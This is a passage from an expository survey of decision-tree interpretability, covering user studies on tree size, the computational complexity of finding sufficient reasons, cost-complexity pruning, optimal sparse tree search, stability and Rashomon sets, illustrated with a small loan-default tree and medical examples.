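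This approach predicts how well people will learn a particular tree instead of setting a fixed limit on size. It suits trees that people need to remember, a use the other experiments did not test, since a tree that is easy to consult may be too long to remember. But a tree that teaches people to classify patients well may not show them everything a larger model does, so hospital staff could still be surprised by the larger model if the hospital continued to use it.

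### Speed, accuracy, confidence and preference

The studies that compared models of different sizes did not all measure the same thing:

| Study | Speed with larger models | Accuracy with larger models | Confidence or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piltaver and colleagues (2016) | Slower, except on trivial questions | No clear effect | Rated harder to comprehend |
| Huysmans and colleagues | Slower | Lower | Less confident |
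| Allahyari and Lavesson | Not measured | Not measured | Judged less understandable on at least one of two datasets |
| Lage and colleagues | Slower | No clear effect | Rated harder to use |

The most consistent result is that people take longer to answer questions about larger models. Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this led people who had difficulty to answer more slowly instead of wrongly. Their accuracy results are therefore weak evidence that a longer model does not cause mistakes. A loan officer with a queue of applicants might put speed first and make more mistakes.

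If a tree with twice as many leaves takes twice as long to read, a patient reader can still understand it. To find the size at which people can no longer understand a tree, an experiment would have to include trees on which they give wrong answers however long they take. The survey by Piltaver and colleagues had too few errors on its easier tasks to come close to that size. Slack and colleagues did find more errors on longer paths, but their tasks also concerned one case at a time.

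Ratings of difficulty are not fully independent of the results on speed, which they seem to support. In their validation study, Piltaver and colleagues used a rating scale that described a "very easy" question as one answered within a few seconds. Participants who noticed they were answering slowly therefore had a reason to choose a harder rating, whatever caused the delay.

People can be confident in wrong conclusions they draw from an explanation that is easy to understand. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, people best understood the stated information when they saw the importance of each feature or a picture of the model's decision boundary. They were also most likely to draw unwarranted conclusions from these explanations, and those who did were more confident than those who recognized what the explanation left out. The model's structure was harder to understand but misled people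 less often. People may therefore describe a small tree as clear and still form false beliefs from it, for example that a feature near the top must be the most important.

### The missing large trees

No experiment described here tested people on a tree with hundreds of leaves, and no user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied tree size. Rawshan, Wang and Lim gave people trees in their 2026 experiment, but they compared the trees to linear weights rather than comparing small trees to large ones.

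Recent papers on new tree-learning algorithms still cite the older studies. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) cites the 2016 survey, and *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) cites the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues.

Some newer trees are outside the range that the survey tested. *Literati* (2026) uses more flexible splits so that trees need fewer leaves. On one dataset, its tree with 20 leaves matches the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. Both are much larger than the trees used to calculate the correlation of 0.97, which had 3 to 10 leaves. Those trees also had simple splits, so the correlation cannot show whether a tree with 20 leaves and more complicated splits is easier to understand than one with 40 leaves and simple splits.

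Testing larger trees would also require different questions, because people can classify cases correctly without understanding the whole tree. Researchers could ask participants whether a missed payment ever lowers the predicted risk, or whether two trees always make the same prediction, and repeat the question for trees with 10, 50 and 250 leaves.

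## What can be computed about trees and linear models

Computing a single prediction from a decision tree or a logistic regression takes little work. Answering other questions takes more work, such as finding which facts about an applicant would have been enough on their own to produce the same decision. Computer scientists compare kinds of model by how quickly the work needed to answer such questions grows with the model's size.

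### Unnecessary conditions on a path

Suppose the lender announces only "will default" or "will repay", with a cut-off at 50%, and prunes the loan tree to three leaves:

- Has the borrower missed a payment before?
  - No: will repay
  - Yes. Does the borrower have high debt?
    - No: will repay
    - Yes: will default

A borrower with a missed payment and no high debt follows a path that contains both facts. But the missed payment doesn't affect the prediction, because the tree predicts repayment for any borrower without high debt.

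A sufficient reason is a set of a case's feature values that fixes the model's prediction, whatever the other features are. For this borrower, "no high debt" is a sufficient reason, but "missed a payment" is not. For a borrower with both problems, only the two facts together are sufficient. Which facts are sufficient also depends on what counts as the prediction. If the leaves showed their default rates of 20%, 40% and 80%, a sufficient reason for the first borrower would need both facts on the path, since removing the missed payment would change the prediction from 40% to 20%.

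Testing debt first would only move the problem to borrowers with high debt and no missed payment. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that for some rules, every tree has this problem. Suppose a lender predicts default for anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. Whatever order the tree tests them in, one path to default will contain nine absent signs and one present sign, although the present sign is sufficient by itself. The previous section's tree for ten pairs of warning signs has the same problem, since its longest path to default has 20 conditions and the last two are sufficient.

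Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs to measure how often a path contains an unnecessary feature. The average was 32.1% of paths for Interpretable AI, which is meant to produce readable trees and which they limited to a depth of 6, and 46.9% for ITI. These paths covered an average of 20.1% of all possible inputs for Interpretable AI and 37.7% for ITI, though the share of real cases could be higher or lower.

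Small trees can also have paths with unnecessary features. The researchers examined 24 published example trees, mostly from textbooks and surveys, and found at least one such path in each. Eight of the trees had three leaves, like the lender's tree, and each of those eight had one such path. The collection was not exhaustive, so the share among all published trees may be lower. Even a method that searches for the best small tree produced a path with five features when two were enough.

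The largest reductions came from deep trees. In a tree trained on thyroid data, one path of 40 conditions reduced to five or six features. This is partly because ITI's trees often test the same feature several times on one path.

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, people should not call decision trees interpretable. But they also provide a program that shortens the explanations. It removes features from the path's conditions one at a time, and puts a feature back only if the case could otherwise reach a leaf with a different label. For the trees from Interpretable AI, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree.

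A single path shows how the tree reached a prediction, but a reader without such a program has to look beyond that path to see which facts the prediction needed. In the three-leaf tree, the reader has to check the other branch to see that the missed payment is unnecessary. In a larger tree, the reader may have to check every leaf with a different label.

### The smallest sufficient reason

Removing unnecessary facts one at a time gives an irreducible reason, which stops being sufficient if it loses any of its facts. This is not always the smallest reason. Suppose the lender predicts default for anyone who has recently lost a job, or who has both a missed payment and high debt:

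- Has the borrower missed a payment?
  - No. Has the borrower recently lost a job?
    - No: will repay
    - Yes: will default
  - Yes. Does the borrower have high debt?
    - Yes: will default
    - No. Has the borrower recently lost a job?
      - No: will repay
      - Yes: will default

A borrower with all three problems reaches a leaf after two questions, one about the missed payment and one about the debt. Neither fact is sufficient alone, so the two together are an irreducible reason. But the job loss, which isn't on the path, would have been sufficient by itself.

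To find the smallest reason, one can list, for each "will repay" leaf, the facts that keep the borrower out of it. In this case, the list for the first leaf contains the lost job and the missed payment, and the list for the second contains the lost job and the high debt. A sufficient reason must include at least one fact from each list. The lost job is on both, so it is enough by itself. A tree with hundreds of such leaves produces hundreds of lists, and finding the fewest facts that include at least one from every list can be very hard, because how many more lists a fact accounts for depends on which facts have already been chosen.

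### Four questions about three kinds of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares trees, linear threshold models and neural networks whose features and predictions are all yes/no. A linear threshold model adds up weights and predicts "yes" if the total is at least zero, so a logistic regression with a fixed cut-off counts as one.

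| Question | Decision trees | Linear threshold models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the prediction? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these facts get a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

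*Polynomial* means that some method always finishes within a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square.

*NP-complete* means a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

For *coNP-complete* problems, a counterexample is quick to check. Researchers believe that *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems and the counting problems known as *#P-complete* are even harder.

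The first two questions are easy to answer for both trees and linear models. In a tree, one can find the smallest change that flips the prediction by counting how many of the case's facts conflict with the path to each leaf that has the opposite label, and taking the lowest count. In a linear model, one changes facts in order of how much they contribute to the current prediction, starting with the largest, until the prediction flips.

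Ranking facts by their contribution also gives a linear model's smallest sufficient reason. In the seizure score 2HELPS2B, BIRDs count for two points and each of the other five features for one. Suppose a hospital acts on any risk of 50% or more, which takes three points, and a patient has BIRDs, a history of seizures and one other pattern. BIRDs alone guarantee only two points, but BIRDs and the history of seizures together guarantee three, so those two facts are sufficient. A tree has no such fixed ranking, and Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for plain trees.

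The last question, how many inputs get a "yes", is easier to answer for a tree than for a linear model, which reverses the earlier order. Every input reaches exactly one leaf of a tree, so a program can work out how many inputs each leaf covers and add up the counts for the leaves labelled "yes". In the three-leaf loan tree, the first leaf covers two of the four kinds of borrower and the other two leaves cover one each. The first leaf and one of the others predict repayment, so the tree predicts it for three of the four kinds. In a linear model, many combinations of weights can add up to a "yes". If there are many weights with many digits, almost every combination may have its own total, and no known shortcut always gives an exact count of the combinations that produce a "yes".

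Point scores avoid this difficulty. 2HELPS2B has 64 combinations of features but only eight possible totals, from 0 to 7. A program can add one feature at a time and count how many combinations give each total. Of the 64 combinations, 47 reach at least three points. Barceló and colleagues prove that this counting takes polynomial time when the weights are small whole numbers, and that a fast approximation exists for other linear models. 47/64 is the chance of a "yes" only if every combination is equally likely, which is rarely true of real patients.

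The results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, except that exact counting is equally hard for linear models and networks. Whether trees or linear models are easier to interpret depends on the question.

### Questions about the whole model

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extends the comparison from one case to the whole model. A whole-model sufficient set is a set of features whose values determine the prediction for every possible case. In the three-leaf loan tree, any such set must include both missed payments and debt.

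A single case can have many irreducible reasons. If a lender predicts default for anyone with at least five of nine warning signs, a borrower with all nine has 126 such reasons, one for each choice of five signs, and the lender could truthfully give any of them. Bassan and colleagues prove that the whole model has only one irreducible set, which contains exactly the features that can change the prediction for at least one case.

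| Question | Tree, one case | Tree, whole model | Linear model, one case | Linear model, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

For a tree, a program can compare every pair of leaves with different labels and check whether the chosen features distinguish them. The income tree with about 2,551 leaves has 3.25 million pairs of leaves, which is manageable for a computer but not for a person.

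Linear models are harder to analyze because a feature can have a nonzero weight and still never affect the decision. Suppose a lender gives two points for each of three warning signs and one point for a fourth, and rejects anyone with at least four points. The first three signs can total 0, 2, 4 or 6. The fourth sign would matter only if they totalled exactly 3, which is impossible. This is easy to see with four features, but when a model has many coefficients with many digits each, a program may have to search a huge number of totals.

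Bassan and colleagues take the result as evidence that linear models are interpretable for one case but not as a whole. Räz's view is that a linear model's formula lets people infer its behaviour everywhere from its behaviour at one point. Räz is discussing the sum, whereas the hardness comes from the cut-off, so the two claims don't conflict. The fourth sign always adds one point to the total, even though it never changes the decision.

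Generalised additive models, which use a curve for each feature, give similar results when every feature has only a few possible values. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, prove that the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason for one case can then be found in polynomial time, but that checking whether a feature ever matters is coNP-complete. With continuous features, the questions about one case can still be answered in polynomial time if the curves are smooth splines, but become hard if the curves are neural networks or combinations of trees. The researchers did not find this dependence on the type of input in ordinary trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends the analysis to models that combine several simpler models.

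### Reasons that hold for most inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other features, including very rare ones, so it can be long. Researchers therefore also study probabilistic reasons, which only have to preserve the prediction with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

These are harder to find in a tree because adding a true fact can lower the probability. Suppose all four kinds of borrower are equally common, and the three-leaf tree predicts "will repay" for a borrower with a missed payment and no high debt. With no facts fixed, a random borrower gets the same prediction 75% of the time. This falls to 50% among borrowers with a missed payment and rises to 100% among those without high debt. A program that removes one fact at a time can therefore get stuck, because a set can fail the test even when a smaller set inside it would pass. *On Computing Probabilistic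 Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that even irreducible reasons of this kind can be hard to find in trees, assuming the features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no.

For the whole model, the probability that fixing a set of features preserves the prediction is averaged over all cases, and fixing another feature never lowers this average. In the three-leaf tree, it is 62.5% with no features fixed, 75% with either feature fixed and 100% with both. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) use this property to prove that an irreducible probabilistic set for a whole tree can be found in polynomial time. They consider such sets more useful than strict ones, which often include nearly every feature. However, a list of the features that usually determine the prediction doesn't show what the prediction is or how it changes.

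### Trees built for short explanations

A designer can build a model whose explanations are short from the start, instead of shortening them after training. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) defines explanation size by what one must tell a customer who asks about their own case. For a tree, this is the path the case follows. For an ordered list of rules, it is the rule that applied and all the earlier rules, because the customer needs to know why none of the earlier ones applied.

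A path may also test the same numerical feature several times. If a borrower's path requires an income above $20,000, at most $60,000 and above $40,000, the lender only has to say that the income is between $40,000 and $60,000. If each feature is counted once, the explanation for these three splits has a size of one.

By this count, a tree can always have the shortest possible explanations without becoming extremely deep. For any *n* cases that a tree can classify without error, there is a tree whose longest explanation uses as few features as possible, and

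depth ≤ 2 × (smallest possible depth) + log₂ *n*.

For 1,000 cases, the last term is about 10. The construction starts with a tree that has a separate branch for every value of a feature, so no path needs to test the same feature twice. It then replaces each split with a short series of yes/no cut-offs on that feature, arranged so that branches with many cases need fewer tests. Some artificial datasets show that a tree may have to be much deeper to use fewer features on its paths.

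A tree can have small explanations and bounded depth and still be large, so a designer who wants people to understand the whole model has to limit the number of leaves separately. Short paths can also contain unnecessary features, as in the three-leaf loan tree.

### A computer's difficulty and a reader's

These results concern the number of steps a computer needs, which may have little to do with what people find difficult. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one for human readers. For example, a computer can easily calculate one prediction of a logistic regression, but many participants in the experiment by Slack and colleagues got it wrong.

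The theory also measures steps relative to the size of the model, which favours large models. Suppose the lender replaced its model with a table listing the prediction for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 yes/no features. A program could answer all four of Barceló and colleagues' questions in time polynomial in the size of the table by trying every combination. By this standard, the table would be at least as interpretable as a tree or a linear model, yet nobody could take it in. The polynomial results for whole trees call for the same caution, because a tree can be vastly larger than a sum that makes the same decisions.

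Computational hardness is a better guide to human limits than computational ease. If no practical method can find the smallest reason in some large tree, a person working by hand is unlikely to find it either, unless they notice a pattern. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for the trees people use. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports that programs could efficiently find the smallest approximate explanations even for large trees.

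Software can also find a short reason for the reader, who then only has to understand it. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite several studies in which explanations of this kind helped people predict a model's output better than additive explanations did. For a large tree, though, the reader would have to either trust the software that the reason is sufficient or check many leaves to confirm it.

The hardness results hardly matter in practice for small trees. A path in a tree of depth 3 contains at most three facts, which gives eight possible subsets to check against at most eight leaves. If facts that are not on the path are included, a full tree of this depth tests at most seven features, which gives 128 subsets. A computer can try them all immediately, and a patient person could check the first eight by hand. People did well on the similar "explain" task in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues,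 which also used small trees.

A lender with a small tree could therefore print a shortened reason at each leaf. The three-leaf tree would give these rules:

- No missed payment: will repay.
- No high debt: will repay.
- Missed payment and high debt: will default.

A borrower with neither problem now matches two rules, which cannot happen with complete paths. The rules still never contradict each other, because each one gives the same prediction as the tree for every borrower it matches.

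## Keeping trees small and what it costs

A learner such as CART usually grows a tree larger than anybody wants and then prunes it, removing splits that improve the predictions too little. The 1984 CART book turned "too little" into a number. Its method, cost-complexity pruning, charges a penalty *α* for each leaf and picks the version of the tree with the lowest

error rate + *α* × (number of leaves).

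If *α* is 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than one prediction in every 100.

### Pruning the loan tree

Suppose the lender labels each leaf of the loan tree "will default" or "will repay", with a cut-off at 50%. These are the best pruned versions of each size:

| Leaves | Splits that remain | Errors in 100 loans | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Missed payment, then debt on both branches | 22 | 0.22 + 4*α* |
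| 3 | Missed payment, then debt only for those who missed one | 22 | 0.22 + 3*α* |
| 2 | Missed payment | 24 | 0.24 + 2*α* |
| 1 | None | 40 | 0.40 + *α* |

The fourth leaf corrects no errors, so any penalty removes it. Three leaves are best while *α* is below 0.02, because the remaining debt split corrects two errors in 100. Two leaves are best between 0.02 and 0.16, because the split on missed payments corrects 16. Above 0.16, the best tree has one leaf and predicts that everyone will repay.

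A program can find these trees without comparing every possible pruned version. For each split, it calculates how much the error rate would rise if a single leaf replaced the split and everything below it, then divides this by the number of leaves this would remove. In the four-leaf tree, the result is 0 for the debt split among borrowers with no missed payment, 0.02 for the other debt split, and (0.40 − 0.22)/3 = 0.06 for the top split. The program removes the split with the lowest figure, recalculates and repeats. After it has removed both debt splits, the figure for the top split is 0.16.

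Growing the tree before pruning it preserves splits that only help in combination, as in the earlier example where borrowers default exactly when they have one of the two problems but not both. With 25 loans in each of the four groups, the first split removes none of the 50 errors. If the learner keeps splitting, the next two splits remove them all, and pruning keeps all four leaves until *α* reaches about 0.17.

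The lender can't choose the penalty *α* by counting errors on the loans used to grow the tree, because an extra split never adds errors there and the largest tree always looks at least as good as a smaller one. Analysts choose the value whose tree predicts best on loans that weren't used to grow it. A lender who wants a more readable tree can choose a larger penalty and see how many more errors it causes.

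The result also depends on what the lender counts as a loss. Pruning first removes a split that changes no label, but a lender that sets interest rates by risk would still find that split useful, because the three-leaf tree gives all 60 borrowers with no missed payment a risk of 20%. If the program measures Gini impurity instead of errors, each of the two debt splits lowers the total by 0.024, so the tree shrinks directly from four leaves to two when *α* exceeds that amount.

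### Searching for the best small tree

Pruning can only remove splits from the tree that greedy growing produced. If the top split was a poor choice, every pruned tree with any splits left still has it. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) object in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that nobody can tell how far such a tree falls short of the best possible one. The gap can be large. For Monk 2, a standard test problem, Rudin, Chen and colleagues show a 16-leaf CART tree next to a 9-leaf tree from GOSDT, the method of Lin and colleagues.

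Like pruning, GOSDT minimizes a loss plus a penalty for each leaf, but it does so over all possible trees. The loss can be the error rate, a weighted error rate or a measure of ranking such as AUC. There are too many trees to try one by one. With 20 yes/no features, and no feature repeated on a path, there are 7,220 full trees of depth 2, about 758 million of depth 3 and about 5 × 10¹⁸ of depth 4.

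The program avoids most of this work by ruling out many trees at once. Suppose the lender sets the penalty at 0.05 per leaf, and the program has already found the two-leaf tree that splits on missed payments, whose error rate plus penalty is 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34. Borrowers with the same values for both features always get the same prediction, so no tree can make fewer than 22 errors on these loans. Any tree with three or more leaves therefore has a total of at least 0.22 + 0.15 = 0.37, and the program can reject all of them without building any. The only other candidates are the two-leaf tree that splits on high debt, at 0.36, and the single leaf, at 0.45, so the tree the program already has is the best.

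GOSDT calculates similar lower bounds for partly built trees, since the errors in a finished leaf remain however the rest of the tree grows. The 30 borrowers with both problems form the same group whichever question comes first, so the program finds the best subtree for them once and stores it for reuse. When the search finishes, the result comes with a proof that no tree has a lower total of errors and penalty, like the certificate that RiskSLIM gives for a point score. The proof covers only past cases and the chosen penalty, so it doesn't guarantee good predictions for new borrowers.

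### How far the search can go

Finding the best tree of limited size is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems in the previous section. In 2017, Bertsimas and Dunn used a general-purpose optimization program to search for such trees. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) reports that this approach could handle only datasets of about 100 cases or trees of depth 2. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019), Hu, Rudin and Seltzer presented what they called the first practical algorithm for yes/no features, and another algorithm, GOSDT, built on it. Some later methods can train on hundreds of thousands of cases.

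Numerical features are still difficult because every distinct value in the data can add a cut-off to try. Some programs reduce the number of cut-offs beforehand by never splitting between neighbouring cases of the same class, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset where this lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) describes two newer methods, Quant-BnB and ConTree, that search the numerical values directly.

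*Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović, 2026) compares 18 orders in which a program can explore the possible trees, with 15 minutes and 32 GB of memory for each run. At larger depth limits, the search ran out of time on almost every dataset, whichever order it used. GOSDT ran out of memory in all their experiments, although they point out that it was designed for numerical features with only a few cut-offs, and their data had many more. A search that runs out of time still returns the best tree it has found, but without proof that it is the best possible.

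A program can also give up on proving that its tree is optimal from the start. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* describes a method that searches thoroughly down to a chosen depth and grows the rest greedily, because a poor split does less harm near the leaves than near the top. The penalty on leaves also speeds up the search. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) leaves GOSDT with a penalty of zero out of its comparison because the program can then rule out too few trees, and the search takes too much computation to be practical. GOSDT is therefore poorly suited to a lender who wants the most accurate tree of any size.

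### What small trees cost in accuracy

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 public datasets. The comparison included both ordinary greedy trees and GOSDT on the 79 datasets with two classes to predict. GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes and predicted almost as well as the greedy trees, but took about 100 times longer to train.

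The greedy trees already had a depth limit of six, so this compares small trees with smaller ones. All the methods were meant to be interpretable, so the results don't measure how much accuracy a neural network would have added. Among these methods, the choice mattered little for classification. Explainable Boosting Machines, which are additive models like those of Caruana and colleagues, did slightly better than the rest, and a simple probabilistic method called naive Bayes did badly. The scores of the others, including logistic regression and both kinds of tree, largely overlapped.

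The differences were much clearer for predicting quantities, such as prices. Explainable Boosting Machines performed best, and greedy trees were in the weakest group with plain linear models. Trees did particularly poorly when the true relationship was close to a straight line, which a tree can only approximate in steps.

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether optimal trees predict better than greedy ones. Bertsimas and Dunn reported an advantage of 1 to 2 percentage points on new cases, while others found that optimal trees did worse. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues attribute most of this difference to depth limits. If both methods have the same limit, the optimal tree tends to predict better. Without a limit, the greedy tree can add splits until it predicts as well as the optimal one.

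In their own comparison, on 109 real datasets and some artificial ones, optimal trees were more accurate than greedy trees with the same number of leaves. As they added training data, greedy trees with no depth limit matched or exceeded the accuracy of the optimal trees but remained much larger. So a lender who switches from a large greedy tree to a small optimal one should expect similar accuracy from a tree that is easier to understand.

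The same researchers describe a 1995 experiment in which Murthy and Salzberg generated data from known trees and then grew greedy trees on the data. The average path in the greedy trees was almost as short as it could be, but the longest path was about twice as long as in the true tree. This suggests that greedy growing adds little work for a reader following a typical case, but more for someone with an unusual case or someone trying to understand the whole tree.

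Making a tree smaller can also improve its predictions for new cases, because a small tree can fit fewer accidental patterns in the training data. *Comprehensive decision tree models in bioinformatics* tested this on 71 datasets by adjusting trees until their diagrams fitted within a fixed space, without considering accuracy. The restricted trees were no less accurate overall than the usually larger trees that the same algorithm produced with its default settings, and they were often more accurate. This result partly reflects the default settings, since careful pruning might have improved the larger trees as well.

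An older worry is that searching thoroughly for the best tree makes overfitting worse, because the search finds more accidental patterns. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues think the worry came from unfair comparisons, in which researchers tuned the size of the greedy trees but not of the optimal ones. When Van der Linden's team tuned both, the optimal trees overfitted less.

### Whether readable models must predict worse

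Limiting a tree's size can never raise the best accuracy a tree can reach on past cases, because every tree with at most eight leaves also has at most sixteen. The limit can raise or lower accuracy on new cases, and researchers disagree about how often readable models are less accurate than other models.

As Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) recall in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. His random forests combine the predictions of many trees, which usually makes them more accurate than a single tree, but nobody can read the result. Jo and colleagues trained small optimal trees under a limit on how differently the model could treat groups such as men and women. On new cases, these trees were right about 4.2 percentage points less often than the most accurate complex models that met the same limit. For a lender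 with 10,000 applicants, that would be about 420 more wrong predictions, though the figure might be different without the fairness requirement.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. She says that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features. She also argues that if a great many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. Billa and colleagues cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, mainly with additive models.

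The two sides are partly talking about different models. Breiman's B for prediction was for single trees, whereas Rudin claims that somebody could build a readable model of some kind that predicts well. An additive model with a curve for each feature might predict as well as a neural network on data where every small tree does worse. Rudin's argument about large numbers of good models is a reason to look for a readable one, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed on a particular dataset, or that the readable model will be a tree with eight leaves.

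Bertsimas and Digalakis found that the difference in performance between a single tree and a more complex model varied even within medicine. On each of six medical datasets, they trained many trees and picked the one with the highest AUC on held-out patients. This tree did better than a random forest on two datasets and nearly as well on a third. Picking the best of many trees overstates its performance if the same patients are used for the final score. A lender can avoid this by choosing the tree on one set of loans and comparing it with the complex model on another. The comparison shows how much performance the lender loses on its own data by using a readable model, which is more useful than an average over other people's datasets.

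### Fewer splits that each do more

Another way to shorten a tree is to make each split more flexible. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* replaces the usual cut-off with a shape function, *f*, which is a curve or set of steps for a single feature. A case goes left if *f*(*x*) is at most zero and right otherwise, so one split can send several separate ranges of values the same way. On a small artificial dataset, an ordinary tree needs six splits and a depth of four, while a tree with shape functions needs two splits and a depth of two.

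The prostate-cancer tree described earlier used two splits to isolate seven patients in a narrow range of one feature. A single shape-function split could do this, but the reader would still have to take in both cut-offs. A more flexible split also makes it easier for a learning algorithm to fit what may be a chance pattern in the data.

*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* proves that its trees never need more splits than ordinary ones and can need far fewer. The proof of the second claim uses a single feature along which the correct label alternates across many intervals. An ordinary tree needs more splits as the number of intervals grows, while the new tree can use a fixed number. But the plot of the shape function *f* for that feature must show all the intervals, so the complexity has moved from the tree into the plot. The method learns each shape function with a small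 decision tree inside the split, and the count of splits leaves out those inner trees.

The change can still help a reader. In a large ordinary tree, the cut-offs for income may appear at different points along a path, with other questions in between, and the reader has to piece them together to see how income matters. A single plot shows them side by side. The researchers use the same argument to defend splits on two features at once, which they display as a heat map. They also add a penalty so that the learner uses such splits only when they help substantially.

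However, a plot is harder to remember than "income above $40,000", and harder to describe to an applicant over the phone. In the experiment by Lage and colleagues, each new concept slowed people down much more than each extra line of rules, but the concepts were written definitions, so the result is only weak evidence about plots. Finding out whether readers gain would require giving some people the six-split tree and others the two-split tree with its plots, then asking both groups the same questions. Until then, the number of cut-offs in the whole model, including those inside the plots, is a fairer measure of size than the number of splits.

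### One changed loan can change the tree

A small tree can also change abruptly when the data change. Suppose one of the 20 borrowers with high debt and no missed payment had defaulted instead of repaying. High debt would then separate the classes slightly better than missed payments (average impurity of 0.359 versus 0.372), so CART would split on debt first.

With a penalty of 0.05, pruning again produces a tree with two leaves. The lender's rule has changed from "predict default for anyone who has missed a payment" to "predict default for anyone with high debt". The two rules give different predictions for everyone who has exactly one of the two problems, so changing one loan in 100 changes the prediction for 30 borrowers. The full four-leaf tree would only have tested the two features in a different order and raised the predicted risk for one group from 40% to 45%. In this example, pruning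 made the tree easier to read but much less stable.

The same problem occurs with real data. Bertsimas and Digalakis trained a tree on half of their training data about patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer, and then retrained it on all of it. The first tree had a depth of four and used five features, while the second had a depth of two and used two. A doctor who had learned the first tree would have had to learn a new one, even though the additional patients came from the same dataset.

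To measure such changes, the researchers pair up the paths of two trees as closely as possible and add up the differences in their conditions and labels. Like the formula for the loan tree, this measure ignores the order of the questions. They express the total as a percentage of an upper limit on how far apart two trees of that depth can be. The two sarcoma trees were 11.21% apart, which seems small only because the upper limit is very high.

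To address this, they train many trees on random samples of the early data and many more on random samples of all the data. They choose a tree from the second collection based on how close it is to the trees in the first and how accurate it is. For the sarcoma patients, this produced two trees that used the same features and differed only by a small shift in one cut-off.

Averaged over the six medical datasets, the most stable trees were 38% closer to the early trees than the most accurate ones were. Their AUC was 4.6% lower (0.763 instead of 0.80), and they were smaller, with 44 nodes instead of 56. In three of the six cases, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC than a tree chosen by ordinary cross-validation, so choosing a stable tree doesn't always reduce accuracy compared with usual practice. But a tree with 44 nodes is still large for a person to understand as a whole, and the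 study doesn't show how stable a tree with four or five leaves would be.

### Many good trees for the same data

Trees change so easily because many different trees can predict almost equally well, and a few cases may determine which one predicts best. Breiman called this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder. Researchers now use "Rashomon set" to mean all models of a given type whose loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest.

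In the original loan data, with a penalty of 0.05, the tree that splits on missed payments has an objective value of 0.34 and the one that splits on high debt has 0.36. With a margin of 0.02, both are in the Rashomon set. Someone who read only the first tree might conclude that debt doesn't matter for default, and someone who read only the second might conclude the same about missed payments. Either reader would then have misunderstood the data despite understanding the tree perfectly. Proving the first tree optimal doesn't prevent this mistake, since it makes only two fewer errors than the second in 100 loans.

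Two trees can have their questions in a different order and still represent the same rule, so a reader should check whether their predictions ever differ before treating them as competing explanations of the data.

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced a way to list every small tree within the margin. An analyst can then check whether a feature appears in all the good trees or only in some. If every good tree used missed payments, the lender would have better evidence that payment history contains information the other features lack. The list can be far longer than any one tree, so an analyst may need software to understand it even when each tree is easy to read.

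Having many trees that predict about equally well also lets the lender pick one that uses features its staff can verify or one that treats applicants more fairly, with little loss of accuracy. But the lender then has to explain to a rejected applicant why it chose that tree when another equally good one would have approved the loan, and the chosen tree doesn't contain that explanation.

### Trees that are too small

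Some researchers object that a tree can be too small. In the position paper *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2014), Alex Freitas argued that a model's size is a poor measure of how well people understand it, and that experts may distrust a model that looks too simple for the problem.

A well-known dataset describes 8,124 mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous. According to its documentation, a single question about smell classifies 98.5% of them correctly. The rule classifies mushrooms that smell of almonds or anise, or have no smell, as edible and all others as poisonous. A tree with only this question is very easy to understand, but it leaves out gills, colour and habitat, and all 120 of its errors are poisonous mushrooms that it labels edible.

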